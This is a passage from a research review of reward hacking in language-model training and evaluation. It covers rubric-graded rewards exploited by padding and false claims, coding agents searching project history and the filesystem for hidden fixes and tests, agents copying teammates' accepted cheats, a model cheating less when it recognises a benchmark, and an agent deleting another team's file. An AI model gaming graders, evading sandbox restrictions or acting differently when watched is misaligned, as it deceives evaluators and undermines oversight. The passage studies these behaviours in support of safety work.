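Suppose a parent asks about a toddler's fever. The rubric awards 3 points for saying when to call a doctor, 3 for warning against aspirin, 2 for recommending fluids and 2 for explaining how to take a temperature. A short, accurate answer that omits only the last item scores 0.8 out of 1. A rambling answer that covers all four items but also claims that antibiotics cure every fever scores 1.

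Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI separated this weakness from ordinary mistakes by the judge. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of three frontier models, not used in training, checked the verdicts.

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly credited to the model and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

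| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on more than four-fifths of medical criteria, but by the end of training, most of the new credit it gave was wrong. As with the recall score for critiques, accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how a judge will perform once a model trains against it.

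Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or made a related point instead of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes.

On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving and reached 0.316. A stronger judge therefore helps, but Mahmoud and colleagues note that it costs substantially more to run, which is partly why weak judges remain common.

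Using a strong judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. On medical questions, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

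The rubrics explain much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to verify a claim, or that forbid something, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share it met of the verifying and forbidding criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer and made more false claims.

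This evidence is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run. The trained models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the final preferences came from other language models, not from doctors. Still, the same three models judged the same answers with and without the rubric, so a difference between judges can't explain the reversal.

The criteria came from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics generated automatically from reference answers. A checklist made this way records what the reference contains but not what its writer left out, such as padding and false claims. A similarity score such as BLEU partly captures those omissions, because padding lowers the score. Replacing an exemplar with a rubric therefore removes the reward for copying the exemplar's wording but adds a reward for mentioning everything.

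According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models tend to exploit checkable rewards by gaming explicit rules, and rubric-based rewards with flattery, self-praise and long answers.

Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes scoring each group of answers on a random part of the rubric, so that a model can't rely on a template that satisfies a fixed list. The part is the same for every answer in a group, which keeps the comparison fair. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends using checkable criteria where possible and showing the judge only the evidence it needs for each one. Neither repair can penalize a fault that no criterion covers.

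Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. With the weak judge, the training reward could not be used this way because it was still rising near the end.

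### Whether a shortcut becomes a habit

A habit learned from a reward can spread beyond the original task. Rogero says OpenAI trained a model to have a "Nerdy" personality using a reward model that happened to favor mentions of goblins and gremlins. The trained model mentioned them more, OpenAI trained later models on some of its outputs, and the habit spread. Near-copies of an exemplar could spread the same way if a developer trained new models on an older model's highest-scoring outputs.

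In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) looked for a more serious habit. Gui gave eight models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Xiaomi and MiniMax three attempts at each of 20 hard tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, all large open-source projects. The developers' fixes existed elsewhere, but the models could not find them because Gui had removed them from the projects' histories, blocked the internet and made the files read-only.

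Nearly every model searched anyway, in three main places:

- **The project's history**, for changes made after the bug report.
- **The version-control system's internal storage**, for deleted changes that might include the fix.
- **The rest of the computer**, for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests.

The models usually started with an honest attempt and began to search for an existing fix when it stalled. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the official fix might still be in the files. In another, GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that a fix existed and tried to download it. When every download attempt failed, it worked out the fix from the code. The models did not search on two of the easier tasks.

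Some of the flagged commands may have been legitimate. Every model that tried to repair FFmpeg's build configuration inspected the installed packages, and Gui accepts that this was part of the task. A few other cases, in which a model only listed the installed libraries, may also have been legitimate. As Gui describes them, the prompts encouraged step-by-step reasoning and tool use, and don't seem to have forbidden searching for an existing fix.

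Whether a search without such a ban counts as cheating depends on the definition. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that evaluations should judge a solution by whether it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no stated rule. By that standard, searching for the developer's fix is cheating. It is also reference-copying, since that fix is the exemplar, although the grader would run tests instead of measuring similarity. Gui counts a fix recited from memory as honest, so the study doesn't measure how often the models copied in that way.

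Gui attributes this shortcut to training environments that leaked the answer. This is reasonable, because a project's history often contains the fix, and a grader that runs tests would reward a model for using it. But the study did not examine how developers trained the models. Programmers also look for existing fixes, so models might have learned the practice from ordinary text and code. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that most known cases were discovered after the fact in frontier systems, where controlled experiments are impractical. Training two otherwise identical models, one with leaked fixes and one without, would test Gui's explanation directly.

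Not all models have this habit. Gui ran Claude Opus 4.8 separately as a baseline, and its only flagged commands were the package checks on the FFmpeg build task.

Experiments on training offer better evidence that reward hacking can spread. Rogero describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organization, in which OpenAI's o3, as training went on, increasingly did what the grader would reward when that conflicted with people's instructions. Anthropic found that a model that learned to exploit its training tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual conversations but not from complex tasks.

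Anthropic reduced the spread by telling the model during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable, so that doing it broke no rule. This method is called *inoculation prompting*. Rogero cautions that researchers don't fully understand why it works and have found gaps in it. These experiments did not use a similarity grader, so they can't show that a model rewarded for near-copies would later deceive anyone.

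### Cheating learned from teammates

Models can also pick up a shortcut without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to write code for particular test inputs and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

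In many of the experiments, agents could also read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, labeled to show which the system had accepted. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most. These results come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
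| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, so catching a cheat did not stop other agents from using it. Approval increased cheating even when agents had no example to follow. When agents saw no teammates' work but read that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and no such message. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

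Using a teammate's cheat differs from copying an exemplar in three ways. First, the system scored programs by running tests, so resembling a teammate's code did not raise a program's score. Second, the agents that cheated in the first experiment took the idea but wrote their own code, so a novelty threshold would have missed them. Third, the teammate's program was itself a cheat, whereas the exemplar in this report's other cases is good work that a model reuses instead of doing the task.

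These experiments never changed the models' weights, and the effect depended heavily on what the agent could still see. After an agent had seen an accepted cheat, it cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have lasting effects if it entered a training set. The practical advice is to mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. This would also suit a developer who reuses high-scoring outputs as exemplars.

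### Newer models and explicit rules

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seem to cheat much less than competitors' models, based on results from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Cawley (2026) covered the finding for TechRadar on December 6 in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The tracker's reward-hacking test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

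The table includes figures from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
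| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These figures compare developers more than they track progress over time, and they cover a broad range of behavior. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. A model could avoid such acts and still return near-copies of the exemplar when a similarity grader rewards copying.

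OpenAI has some evidence of improvement between its models. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's low rate of cheating on a test may partly reflect its ability to recognize the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt models into a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior. The rates for the previous version, Fable 5.1, were 57% and 53%. The newer model therefore cheated less even when the prompt didn't mention a benchmark, but its benchmark scores may overstate the improvement. The results came from a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

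Explicit rules also reduce cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity puzzles that require breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. With a neutral prompt, the models cheated or tried to in 33.0% of runs, mostly by searching for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's files. With a severe prompt that listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%.

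A few sentences of text had a large effect, though part of it probably came from models following a rule they hadn't been given before, since the neutral prompt allowed unrestricted web searches. Eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating under the severe prompt, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward the test's own files.

Four models cheated more often when told not to, but some of these increases could be due to chance. Each model tried each puzzle only once per prompt, so one more case of cheating raises a model's rate by more than four percentage points.

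Instructions did much less in an earlier test by METR. According to Rogero, the rate of reward hacking was 80% both with the original prompt and after the researchers added "Please do not cheat." *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) similarly concludes that safety reminders give agents "only superficial protection". The severe prompt may have worked better because it named the forbidden actions, although the models were also newer and the tasks different.

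Recent models still cheat when they can. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks. A developer should therefore state plainly which kinds of copying the task allows, because this takes almost no effort, but should not rely on the statement alone.

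### What a ban on copying would cost

A strict novelty rule penalizes honest work that happens to match the exemplar and rewards unnecessary changes. The table shows both effects for a bug fix. The basic reward is the share of tests the fix passes. The novelty rule subtracts twice the amount by which similarity to the developer's fix exceeds 0.8.

| Fix | Tests passed | Similarity | Reward without the rule | Reward with the rule |
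|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recited from memory | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Worked out honestly, but identical | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Correct but needlessly complicated | 100% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Different, and wrong in a rare case | 80% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The rule lowers the reward for reciting the fix, as intended, but it also lowers the reward for the honest match. Both now score below a fix that fails a fifth of the tests. The needlessly complicated version gets the highest reward because the tests don't measure whether code is easy to read. Over many tasks, a model could learn to avoid standard solutions.

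Detectors put honest matches at a disadvantage, because they also flag work that only looks suspicious. In Vaid's first experiment, only 78% of the programs that the automatic detector flagged were cheats. After Vaid revised it, the figure rose to at least 99.4% in the next six experiments. Kouremetis had to exclude ordinary research into hacking techniques and legitimate commands that happened to contain the name of the answer file. Both studies used further review to correct such errors, but reviewing every output in a training run is harder.

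The harm from needless changes is harder to estimate. The closest evidence comes from image generation, where training only for difference from a photograph made some subjects lose the features that identified them. Needless changes can also do harm in text and code. A medical answer should repeat the recommended dose exactly, and a programmer who needs encryption should usually call a well-tested library instead of writing their own. A reviewer could measure this harm by comparing outputs from models trained with and without the rule and counting the changes that made a good exemplar worse.

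Hiding the exemplar from the model avoids both problems when the task allows it. With Gui's cleaned project histories, models could not look up the fix, but they were not penalized for arriving at the same one themselves. When the model needs the exemplar to do the task, the developer can reward the required change directly, by measuring a program's speed or an edit's accuracy, and let the model copy everything else.
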